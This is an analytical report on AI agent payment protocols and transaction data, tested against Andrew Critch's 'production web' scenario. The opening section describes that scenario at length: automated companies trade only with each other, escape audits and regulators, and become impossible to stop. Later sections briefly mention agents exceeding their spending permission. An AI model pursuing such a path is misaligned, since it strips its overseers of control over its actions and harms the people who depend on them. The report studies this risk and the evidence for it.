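# How much AI agents trade with each other, and whether it points to a machine-run economy

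## The production web story and the terms needed to test it

A production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no input from companies outside it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The essay contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single machine, company or person causes the extinction.

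For some years there was little evidence to test the production web story against. That changed when developers began giving money to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. By late 2026, public ledgers held well over a hundred million small payments that such agents may have made. People disagree about whether those payments are the start of a machine-run economy or a sideline of the software business, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the story predicts.

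### The story as Critch told it

In Critch's first version, labelled 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use the tools fall behind their competitors, so the tools spread through nearly every industry, and in some companies they take over the chief executive's job.

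Heavily automated companies respond to offers faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, and the most automated ones then start trading with each other. Critch places them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can supply everything they need. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers have received very generous retirement packages.

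By this point, waiting for people at banks to handle money slows the companies down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Governments lose the paper trail that ordinary money leaves, and auditors learn little. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Antitrust suits are hopeless because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are enjoying plentiful, cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, the factories are too widespread, well defended and necessary for daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies then exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Whether a closed machine economy would have to harm people at all is a separate dispute.

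Critch then retells the story with some details changed. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and companies use the assistant to build automated negotiators. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Regulators in 1c also resist more, demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how the spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Governments in 1c find no way to shut the network down without a civil war.

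Critch thinks none of these differences affects the outcome, because every version is a "robust agent-agnostic process", where "agent" means any actor, whether a person, a company or a program. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agnostic about who does what because the people at the front can change without changing the destination.

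The process in the production web is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop, which pulls the world back on course after a disturbance. If a company, a bank or a country slows down to keep people involved, faster rivals take its business. Machines end up doing the work whether managers are replaced before or after engineers, and whether banks automate or lose their customers to automated competitors.

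This makes the story harder to test than it looks. If the steps can come in almost any order and from almost anyone, a missing step refutes very little. If agents in 2026 had made all their payments through ordinary banks, for example, that would count against version 1a but not against 1c. Evidence can still test two parts of the story. The first is the pressure, meaning whether companies that take people out of their dealings win business from those that don't, and then prefer each other as partners. The second is the end state, which every version shares.

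The fast variant, 1d, may be the most relevant one for anybody reading payment records. A fictional company launches a digital currency and, to create demand for it, releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which here are programs that act as businesses and earn their own money. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and construction of their mines and factories begins within six months. In 1d, payments between programs come before physical industry, whereas in 1a the companies are already building things when they change currency. The opening weeks of 1d would look roughly like a burst of machine payments with no factories behind it, but so would a passing fashion among developers.

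### The ascended economy and the later retellings

Critch credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with an earlier name for such a network, the "ascended economy". In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software, and each change makes sense as a way to increase profit. An algorithm-run fund then buys the company, and the company's batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other companies of the same kind. Together, these companies produce all the outward signs of economic growth without serving anyone.

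Alexander also describes the closed loop in its simplest form. One company uses steel to make mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever without a human customer.

Alexander then argues against this picture. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, and so on up the chain. A loop serving nobody could therefore form only by accident or because some very rich person wanted one. Humans should also remain the shareholders of last resort. Alexander allows that small distortions might add up over a hundred layers of companies, but concludes that the future probably won't be like this, because superintelligent AI would upset everything before an economy could grow up around it.

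The objection about customers is a good one, and Critch's story answers only half of it. Critch gives automated companies a reason to buy from each other that doesn't depend on an accident or an eccentric billionaire. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), a classification of society-scale risks from AI that Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, states that companies under competitive pressure complete deals faster by choosing fully automated partners. That explains how these companies could come to rely only on each other for supplies, but not why they would stop needing human customers. The 2021 versions cover that step in a single sentence near the end.

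The 2023 retelling adds freight and logistics to the list of industries and drops digital currency. Auditors now fail simply because the companies leave few human-readable records. The ending is a little less absolute, since Critch and Russell can imagine people physically shutting the network down, though this would cause decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

By 2024 Critch had renamed the danger "industrial dehumanization". In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch divides industry into a machine economy (mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight) and a human economy of sectors that machines don't need, such as health care, agriculture and education. Critch still treats competition as a cause, but now gives a large role to people who accept replacement by machines, and guesses that 1 to 10%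 of humanity will accept it.

In the essay, Critch also gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in this way and die out. He put most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, after the arrival of AI with general human-level ability. On that timetable, the story's decisive events are still years off, so a small agent economy in 2026 is not evidence against the story, and a busy one would not be strong evidence for it.

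### What the story commits its holder to

Stripped of its plot, the production web comes down to seven claims about the world that somebody could in principle observe:

1. Automated companies trade with each other, and they prefer each other to slower partners.
2. No person signs off on the individual deals.
3. The companies buy a growing share of their inputs from other automated companies, until they buy nothing from anyone else.
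4. The trade covers physical production: materials, land, buildings, power and machines.
5. Deals go through too fast for people to take part in them.
6. People cannot work out from the records what the companies are doing or why.
7. Nobody can stop the network at a bearable cost.

This report calls the share in the third claim "closure". If an automated company spends $1,000 a month, with $50 going to other automated companies and $950 to a landlord, a power utility and a chip supplier run by people, its closure is 5%. A full production web has a closure of 100%. Closure covers only purchases, so a network could reach 100% while still selling most of its output to humans, as Critch's companies do for much of the story.

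The versions support some of the seven claims better than others. Physical production and the inability to stop appear in every version. The claim about unreadable records has weaker support, because the regulators in version 1c ask for reports and still lose control, through competition between countries. Critch never describes human sign-off disappearing, but software that runs a company and closes deals at machine speed leaves no room for it.

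Closure and physical production probably deserve the most weight. Programs that sell each other web data at high speed and without approval would satisfy the first, second and fifth claims, but they would shut down if the servers' owners stopped paying for electricity.

### Agents, APIs, blockchains and stablecoins

The production web story is about companies, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about agents, which are much smaller. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals and adapt as conditions change. In the agents relevant here, a language model makes the choices, whereas an ordinary script repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents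 coordinate on a larger task. If one owner runs all the agents, their exchanges are closer to work inside a firm than to trade.

Agents get much of what they buy through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program requests data or a service from another. A weather app on a phone gets its forecast this way. A seller can charge for each request, and the exchange can happen without a web page or a human shopper.

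A blockchain is a digital ledger of signed transactions, with copies shared across many computers. According to the *blockchain* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, each block of transactions has a cryptographic link to the one before it, so older entries become harder to alter as new blocks are added.

A stablecoin is a token on such a ledger whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Understanding Stablecoins*, Adrian, Bains and colleagues (2025) explain that issuers usually back the coins one for one with short-term assets that are easy to sell. They also found that people still used stablecoins mostly to trade other crypto assets, with buying things a minor use.

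*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a developer who loads an agent's wallet with USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. The agent then pays for services as it works, without anyone approving each purchase. It might buy fresh information, query a more capable model or have a tool check code for security flaws. More than 87% of the payments in the article's data were for less than 10 cents, and the fee on a card payment that small can exceed the price of the service.

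One detail of this arrangement runs against version 1a. Anyone can look up the amount and time of every payment on a public blockchain, whereas Critch expected digital currency to destroy the paper trail. But the blockchain doesn't show who controls a wallet or what a payment was for. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that agents' owners can register their wallets publicly, but most don't, and no one verifies the claims of those who do. An auditor in 2026 therefore has a poor idea of whose payments these are.

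### Early stage or marginal niche

People who look at these payments have come to two quite different conclusions.

The first is that they are the early stage of a large machine economy. Grigera Naón reports figures from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services with crypto. On one blockchain, Base, x402 had carried about 1,500 payments by the middle of 2025. A little over a year later, the total had passed 138 million. Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, expects exponential growth to continue because each new buyer or seller makes the network more attractive to others.

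Before most of those payments took place, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had reached a similar expectation. They wrote in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the current path leads to a vast economy in which agents deal with each other too fast for direct human oversight. They assume this and don't measure it. They also expect that economy to be "permeable", meaning that events in it affect the human economy and vice versa. If it were fully permeable, it would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy. An agent economy could therefore become enormous without ever closing in Critch's sense, so evidence of its size alone would not show whether it had closed.

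The other conclusion is that agent trade is marginal and its headline total is inflated. Hodge counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025, a small sum for an entire payment system over more than a year. Hodge then excluded about half of that total because it came from wallets that paid themselves or from other suspicious or thin traffic. Of the rest, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like payments by agents. The range is wide because a script and an agent leave the same record, and Hodge concedes that the method may miss agents that pay only one service.

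Both conclusions can be right about 2026, because an early stage can look like a niche, though most niches never grow into anything larger. The disagreement is about whether agents will go on to make larger purchases from more independent sellers, whether those sellers will themselves be automated, and whether any of the money will start to reach the mines, power plants and factories that Critch's story depends on.

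## Deciding which transactions count as agent-to-agent

In an agent-to-agent transaction, AI agents with different owners make the buying and selling decisions. Almost no published figure measures exactly this. Payment companies count orders that agents place in ordinary shops, blockchain analysts count payments between wallets, and companies that sell software to retailers count sales in which AI had some part. Confusing these measures can throw off an estimate of the agent economy's size by a factor of a thousand or more, so it makes sense to define the categories before looking at any totals.

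### Five questions for each transaction

1. Who chose the purchase: a person, a program, or a programmer who fixed it in advance?
2. Did a person approve it each time (human sign-off), in advance and within limits (a standing mandate), or not at all?
3. Does a program also decide on the seller's side?
4. Do the two sides have different owners?
5. Is the deciding software a language-model agent or a fixed program?

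A transaction passes the strict test if one language-model agent decided for the buyer, another with a different owner decided for the seller, and no person approved the deal.

Choosing a purchase means picking the item, the supplier or both. If someone asks for a particular kettle from a particular shop and the agent only fills in the order form, the person chose. The person also decides if the agent must get approval before buying, as when it finds a flight and waits for permission to book it.

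The question about the seller probably excludes more transactions than any other. Agents mostly buy from web shops and APIs with posted prices, where a server checks the payment and delivers the goods without deciding anything. The same is true when an agent pays to query a more capable language model, since that model didn't set the price and can't bargain over it. But an agent might run a shop with posted prices and change them itself, so classifying a transaction requires knowing who can alter the terms of sale.

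Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers orders across the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants. In the week of November 23, 80% of agents' orders went through the shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent browsed, filled the cart and typed in the payment details as a human shopper would. Some shops don't want agents as customers, and Forter warns merchants that their bot filters may be turning them away. The other 20% of orders went through a commerce protocol, in which the shop gives the agent direct access to its checkout. These orders look more like trade between two machines, although the checkout doesn't decide what to charge.

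The ownership question removes payments between one company's own agents, which are internal work and not trade.

The last question excludes scripts, which can't come to prefer automated suppliers as the companies in Critch's story do. It is the least principled of the five questions, because the companies in the story don't have to run on language models. Excluding older trading programs keeps the count focused on what is new, but they are still relevant as a comparison.

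An assessor often won't be able to answer all five questions. Scripts and agents leave the same payment record, as Hodge conceded, and a blockchain doesn't show whether anyone approved a purchase. The assessor should record those cases as "unknown" and leave them out of the strict count.

### Eight cases

The examples below are fictional. "Near" means that a transaction fails exactly one of the five questions.

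| Transaction | Who chose | Approval | Seller's side | Owners | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a kettle and a person buys it | Person | Each time | Posted price | Different | Language model, advice only | Outside |
| An agent picks a laptop and pays with a card that has a $900 limit | Agent | Standing mandate | Posted price | Different | Language-model agent | Near: no agent sells |
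| An agent pays a fixed-price API for weather data | Agent | Standing mandate | Posted price | Different | Language-model agent | Near: no agent sells |
| A scheduled script pays the same API every hour | Programmer | Standing mandate | Posted price | Different | Fixed script | Outside |
| Two companies' agents negotiate and close an order for packaging | Agent | Standing mandate on both sides | Agent | Different | Language-model agents | Strict |
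| The same agents negotiate, but a manager approves the deal | Agent | Each time | Agent | Different | Language-model agents | Near: human sign-off |
| A company's planning agent pays its research agent | Agent | Standing mandate | Agent | Same | Language-model agents | Near: no trade between owners |
| Two funds' programs make a high-frequency trade | Trading program | Standing mandate | Trading program | Different | Fixed programs | Near: no language model |

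Only the packaging order counts as agent-to-agent. The agent's purchase of weather data fails one question and the script's fails three, although the two payments could look identical on a public ledger.

The near cases also show how quickly the count could change. If the owner of the weather API let an agent set its prices, every purchase by another agent would become a strict agent-to-agent transaction, even though the same data would still go to the same buyers for about the same money. A sudden jump in the strict count could therefore come from a software update at a few large sellers, and an assessor should check for that before treating the jump as growth of a machine economy.

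### Macro commerce and micro commerce

Visa, the card network, and Artemis, a blockchain analytics firm, divide the field differently in *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* (2026), a study that Visa paid for. In what they call macro commerce, an agent acts for a person, for example by booking a flight or managing a subscription. The sums are about what people usually spend online, and existing card systems can handle them. Micro commerce consists of small, frequent payments from one piece of software to another, often for an API request or a little computing time. These payments are usually well under a dollar. (Visa's summary puts the average at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals for x402 work out to about 14 cents.)

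Card fees make stablecoins better suited to very small purchases, so two payment systems are developing side by side. A single task can involve both. An agent planning a trip might spend a few cents in stablecoins on fare data and then put a $400 ticket on a card. Visa and Artemis expect this sort of mixture, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). An assessor should therefore classify each payment separately rather than the task as a whole.

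The split between macro and micro commerce is of limited use for testing the production web story. Micro commerce, in which software pays software, is broader than agents trading with agents because it includes scheduled scripts and fixed-price APIs, where no agent decides for the seller. The trade that Critch describes also doesn't clearly fit either category. When one automated company buys $50,000 of steel from another, no agent is shopping for a person and the payment is large. An assessor who tracked only macro and micro commerce could miss the production web's most important transactions.

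### AI-referred, AI-influenced and agent-placed

Reports on retail use three other measures, and Forter is unusually clear about the differences between them.

AI-referred traffic is a count of visits, whether or not the visitor buys anything. Adobe, whose analytics software many retailers use, counts shoppers who reach a retail site by clicking a link in a generative AI tool.

AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part, even if a person completed them. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, attributed 20% of worldwide orders in Cyber Week 2025 to AI influence through personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service. Shops used software to recommend products long before language models existed, so an order can count as AI-influenced even if no agent or chatbot was involved. The category also includes sales in which the retailer's agent,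 rather than the buyer's, helps sell something to a human.

An agent-placed order is one that the agent completed itself, including the payment. These orders are a very small subset of AI-influenced sales. Referred visits overlap with both categories because some visits end in a purchase. AI can also influence a sale without a referral, through a recommendation on the shop's own site.

Loose wording hides these differences. The title of Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* could suggest that machines spent the money, but the figure is for sales that AI and agents influenced. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) justifies its title partly with the finding that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, which may only mean that they asked a chatbot for gift ideas.

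Two measures of AI's role in the 2026 Thanksgiving sales differ by a factor of almost 3,800. Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of the week's $357 billion in online sales worldwide, or about a fifth (MacAndrew, 2026, *Salesforce forecasts USD $84B American Cyber Week spending*). But the payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026).

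The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because Salesforce's is a forecast for the whole world, whereas Stripe counted only the orders it processed. Salesforce's "Cyber Week" also lasts seven days (GeekRadar, *Cyber Week lasts five days at Adobe and seven at Salesforce*, 2026), while Stripe's figure covers four. These differences are far too small to explain the gap. If Stripe processed only 1% of agents' spending, the total would be $2 billion, still less than 3% of Salesforce's figure.

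Agent activity over the same weekend looks different again when measured by growth. Forter found that agents were placing orders at 197 times the level of the 2025 season. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that spending through agents on Stripe rose 95% from one Friday to the next. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a 393% rise in AI-referred traffic to US retail sites in the first quarter of 2026, along with an analysis in which AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. I see no reason to doubt these growth figures, but they start from such a small base that they don't show how large the activity is.

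None of these figures is a count of strict agent-to-agent transactions. Even when an agent placed the order, usually only the buyer had an agent deciding for it, so the strict total for the weekend was probably close to zero.

### When a person approved the budget but no purchase

Standing mandates are the hard case to classify. Suppose a newsletter owner lets an agent spend up to $200 a month on data, and the agent makes 900 small payments. The owner approved the monthly limit but never saw the suppliers, prices or items.

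This could reasonably be called human approval. Employees with company cards often buy supplies without asking first, and the company is still considered to control its purchasing. The mandate caps the possible loss, and the owner can withdraw it. Consumer products work similarly. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba describes, lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets.

But an employee can explain a strange purchase and lose their job over it. Visa acknowledges that when an agent makes a mistake, it isn't obvious whether the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be held responsible. A spending limit also doesn't restrict who gets the money. The newsletter's agent could move all $200 from human-run suppliers to automated ones without breaking its mandate, which is the kind of shift predicted in the production web story.

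For counting purposes, the second argument seems stronger. A purchase under a standing mandate should count as the agent's decision if the mandate left the agent something to decide. One test is whether the owner could have named both the item and the seller beforehand. "Buy this kettle from this shop when it costs less than $40" leaves only the timing open, so the owner made the choice, whereas "Find me a good kettle for under $40" leaves the choice to the agent.

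Mandates also differ greatly in how much control they leave the owner. An assessor should record the spending limit, the permitted kinds of purchase, the expiry date and whether anybody reviews the purchases afterwards. A $10 limit with a weekly review preserves far more control than entrusting an agent with more than $10,000, as Faisal reported some shoppers did on Black Friday. Purchases under either mandate fit the claim that no person approves individual deals, but if the owner can easily cancel the mandate, they don't support the claim that nobody can stop the network.

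When agents hire other agents, each owner may have approved a budget without anyone having approved the whole chain of purchases. For example, the newsletter's agent might pay $20 to another company's research agent, which then spends $3 of its own budget on a database. The newsletter's owner has no authority over that $3, and the research company's owner may not know that the newsletter exists.

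Purchases with no approval should be rare by comparison. Somebody has to put money into an agent's wallet, and the balance crudely limits its spending even if the owner sets no other limit. The clearest exceptions would be an agent that exceeds its permission and one that spends its own earnings without a cap, as the self-funding programs do in Critch's version 1d.

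## How agent payment protocols work and where a human approves

An agent payment protocol is a published set of rules by which an agent can request, authorize and complete a payment. The choice of protocol affects whether anyone has to approve a purchase, what limits an owner can enforce, and what an outsider can learn about the payment afterwards. At least half a dozen protocols existed by late 2026. Developers use x402 and MPP mainly to charge software for web requests, while AP2, UCP, ACP and the card networks' schemes are for agents that shop on someone's behalf.

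### An x402 payment, step by step

The 138 million payments mentioned in the first section went through x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago but websites rarely used. A payment involves a client (the buyer's software), a server (the seller's) and usually a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller.

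Suppose an agent wants market data that costs one cent. The steps below follow Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, and the values come from an example in the x402 specification.

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The server answers "402 Payment Required" and lists the price, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a time limit of 60 seconds. The price appears as 10,000 because USDC divides into millionths of a dollar.
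3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer authorization. This names the payer's address, the seller's address, the amount, the times between which it is valid, and a random number that stops anyone from using it twice. No money has moved yet.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
5. The server forwards the authorization to the facilitator, which checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the time window and the match with the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through.
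6. If everything is in order, the server prepares the data.
7. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, usually pays the network fee, and waits for confirmation. This completed transfer is the settlement.
8. The server delivers the data along with the transaction's reference number.

The signature in step 3 follows EIP-3009, a standard that lets one party sign a token transfer and another submit it. The buyer therefore doesn't need to hold a second cryptocurrency for network fees. The facilitator never holds the buyer's money, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare notes in its documentation. On Solana, another blockchain, the buyer signs a complete transfer transaction instead.

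None of these steps requires a person, and the specification explicitly excludes client-side budget management from its scope. A developer could require the owner's approval before every signature, or let the wallet spend until its balance reaches zero, and either design would comply with x402. The server's reply fixes the price, so there is no bargaining.

Some servers don't wait for step 7 and deliver as soon as the facilitator has approved the authorization, so a buyer may get the data without paying if the transfer later fails. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions and found that each broke at least one of eight basic security rules. It identified 31 vulnerabilities. Some let a buyer take goods for free, and others could leave an honest buyer with nothing after paying. The operators acknowledged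 the problems and introduced mitigations.

### The record that remains

The blockchain records the two wallet addresses, the token, the amount and the time of the payment. It doesn't record what was bought, because the fields the wallet signs for the transfer don't include the web address of the data.

The record also has no field for the kind of payer or for a person's approval. The specification defines a client as "any application or agent", and x402's *Client / Server* page describes the exchange as compatible with both human applications and automated agents. Because the record lacks these fields, the answers to the five questions in the previous section are often "unknown" for x402.

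A public register of agents, which has existed since January 2026, could fill part of this gap. Under the ERC-8004 standard, owners can give each agent an identity on a blockchain and list the wallet where it receives money. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registrations by mid-May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service. Most of the others were placeholders, so a registered wallet is poor evidence that an agent is using it.

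### Why small payments moved to stablecoins

Accepting a card online in the US typically costs the seller 2.9% of the sale plus 30 cents. On a three-cent purchase, the seller would owe about 30 cents in fees, ten times the purchase price.

The equivalent cost for x402 is roughly $0.0017 per transaction, estimated from figures in Wang and colleagues. Facilitators and others had spent about $202,000 on network fees across 119 million transactions.

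| Price of the purchase | Card fee | Card fee as share of price | Network fee | Network fee as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $0.30 | about 30,000% | $0.0017 | 170% |
| $0.03 | $0.30 | about 1,000% | $0.0017 | 5.7% |
| $0.50 | $0.31 | 63% | $0.0017 | 0.3% |
| $50 | $1.75 | 3.5% | $0.0017 | under 0.01% |

Using stablecoins can cost more than the network fee, since a facilitator may charge for its service and exchanging dollars for USDC can cost money too. But the gap at three cents is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. Stripe's *MPP* documentation lists minimum payments of 50 cents by card and one cent by stablecoin, which fit the same arithmetic.

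Cards can still handle tiny purchases if the buyer pays in advance. If an owner buys $20 of credit from one data seller, the card fee is $0.88, or 4.4%, and the credit covers 666 purchases at three cents each. Prepaying this way costs slightly less than settling each purchase on a blockchain. Stablecoins are most useful when an agent buys a little from many sellers and has no account with any of them, which is also when the owner is least likely to know the sellers.

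Forrester's *Why Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* attributes the failure of earlier attempts at very small payments to human hesitation: people dislike having to decide whether something is worth a few cents. This may have mattered more than fees, but like a fee, the time spent deciding adds to the cost of a purchase. If approval takes ten seconds and the person's time is worth $20 an hour, approving a three-cent purchase costs 5.6 cents, nearly twice its price. Owners therefore have a reason to stop approving such purchases, which is a very small-scale example of Critch's competitive pressure, although they give up very little control by doing so.

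### MPP and its spending sessions

When a purchase costs a tenth of a cent, the network fee alone exceeds the price. In March 2026, Stripe and Tempo, which runs a payments blockchain, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which includes a way to avoid this problem.

A single MPP payment works much like one in x402. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) describes the core exchange. The client requests something, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The client then pays or signs, and the server verifies the payment and returns the goods with a receipt. The main difference from x402 is that the seller can offer cards, stablecoins or other methods in the same reply, and the client chooses one.

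For continuous use, MPP has sessions, which Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares to the hold that a gas station places on a card before the driver fills the tank. The newsletter agent from the previous section could use one to buy news items at a cent each:

1. The agent deposits $12 in escrow, a blockchain account that neither side can empty at will.
2. For the first item, it signs a voucher that entitles the seller to $0.01. For the second it signs a new one for $0.02, and so on. Each voucher replaces the one before it.
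3. The seller checks each signature, which takes microseconds, and sends the item. Nothing reaches the blockchain.
4. After 900 items, the seller submits the last voucher and receives $9. The other $3 goes back to the agent's wallet.

If each blockchain entry cost the same $0.0017 as above, the fees for the session's two entries, one to open it and one to close it, would total about a third of a cent for 900 purchases. x402's basic scheme would have recorded 900 entries. Transaction counts are therefore not comparable across protocols, and a fall in the count could simply mean that agents had moved to sessions.

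The deposit strictly limits spending in one session, since the seller can't claim more than the agent signed for and the agent can't sign for more than the deposit. But an agent with $200 in its wallet could open another session as soon as the first deposit ran out, unless its owner had restricted the wallet itself. In Tempo's demonstration, a person gives the software a simple standing mandate by authorizing $10 once, and the software then signs all the vouchers.

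Ryan and colleagues recommend that clients, particularly browser wallets, get explicit confirmation from the user rather than respond automatically to payment requests. This is a "should" in the language of internet standards, so developers may ignore it if they have a reason. Stripe's guide for sellers describes a sequence with no person in it, in which the agent authorizes the payment and retries the request.

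### Google's AP2 and UCP

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for larger payments, where someone may later dispute what the agent had permission to do. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of a person's consent.

When the person is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs an offer for it. The person reviews the offer and approves it by signing a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money. According to a summary by the payments company Eco, the agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the person's payment details and receives a payment credential. The agent passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the mandate matches its offer and starts the payment. Both sides get receipts.

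A person who will be absent at the time of purchase signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain constraints, such as the permitted merchants and acceptable items, instead of a finished cart. Under the AP2 specification, the agent later assembles a cart, the merchant signs an offer and asks for a suitable mandate, and the agent selects one whose constraints cover the purchase. By the test in the previous section, an open mandate for any laptop from any of 50 shops would make the purchase the agent's decision.

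Of these protocols, AP2 produces the most useful evidence about human approval, because its signed mandates record whether a person approved a particular cart or only a set of limits. However, the mandates go to the companies involved in the payment rather than to a public ledger, which makes them hard for outside assessors to examine.

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers catalogues and the details of checkout, which AP2 does not. A shopping platform and a business each publish a profile of the features they support, and the business works out which ones they share. According to the UCP specification, the checkout can include AP2 mandates if both support them. Otherwise, the purchase depends on whatever approval the shopping platform asks for.

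### OpenAI's ACP, the card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) connects a chatbot to a merchant's own checkout. The chatbot sends the merchant the chosen items, and the merchant returns a total with tax and delivery. Once the shopper confirms, the chatbot sends a payment token that works only for that merchant and only up to a set amount. The merchant charges the token and ships the goods. VentureBeat describes ChatGPT as an intermediary that passes information between buyer and merchant, so a person still makes the purchase. OpenAI's Instant Checkout feature, which was built on ACP, struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

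The card networks have concentrated on identifying agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent attaches a digital signature to its requests so merchants can tell it from a malicious bot. The agent still pays with a card. Mastercard Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens to use instead of the customer's card number. Visa also issues tokens that work only for a particular agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Card networks can therefore recognize at least some agent payments with far more confidence than an analyst studying a blockchain, but they decide how much of that data to publish.

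In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay with Visa cards once the user had given permission. Axios reported that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually use this to buy APIs or more computing from AI models, within limits set by the user. Agents would then be using cards for the same kinds of purchases as x402 and MPP, at least when the purchase is large enough to justify the card fee.

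On November 13, OpenAI launched a more cautious product, ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, buy things on websites. It was built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay without seeing the real card.

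Wallet therefore required human sign-off for every purchase at launch. OpenAI expected to add, over time, the limits that Wahba describes, which would let customers restrict spending, categories of goods or periods of time. If it does, purchases could move from sign-off to standing mandates without any visible change in the merchants, cards or amounts.

### The protocols compared

| Protocol | What agents buy | How payment settles | Where a person approves | Limits | Who can reverse it | Who can see the volume |
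|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Data, API requests, computing | Usually stablecoins on a public blockchain | Only if the wallet asks | Wallet balance, plus any limits in the wallet's software | Nobody, though the seller can send a refund | Anyone, without the payer's identity or the item |
| MPP | The same, plus metered services | Stablecoins, cards and other methods | Recommended before payment, often once per session | Session deposit, plus the wallet's own limits | The card issuer for cards, nobody for stablecoins | The companies involved; for blockchain sessions the public sees only totals |
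| AP2 | Goods and services from merchants | Mostly cards, with bank transfers and digital currencies planned | On the final cart, or in advance on an open mandate | Merchants, items and spending | Depends on the payment method | The companies involved |
| UCP | Goods and services from merchants | Through the merchant's payment provider | In the shopping platform, or by AP2 mandate | Those in the mandate or platform | Depends on the payment method | The merchant, platform and payment companies |
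| ACP | Goods from merchants | Through the merchant's payment provider | At the final confirmation | Merchant and amount | Usually the card issuer | The merchant, chatbot company and payment companies |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | Anything that merchants sell by card | Card networks | In the agent's app, each time or in advance | Token tied to an agent, plus the user's limits | The card issuer | Networks, banks and merchants |
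| ChatGPT Wallet | Goods from websites | Card networks | Before every purchase | Each approval covers one purchase; wider limits planned | The card issuer, in eligible disputes | OpenAI, networks, banks and merchants |

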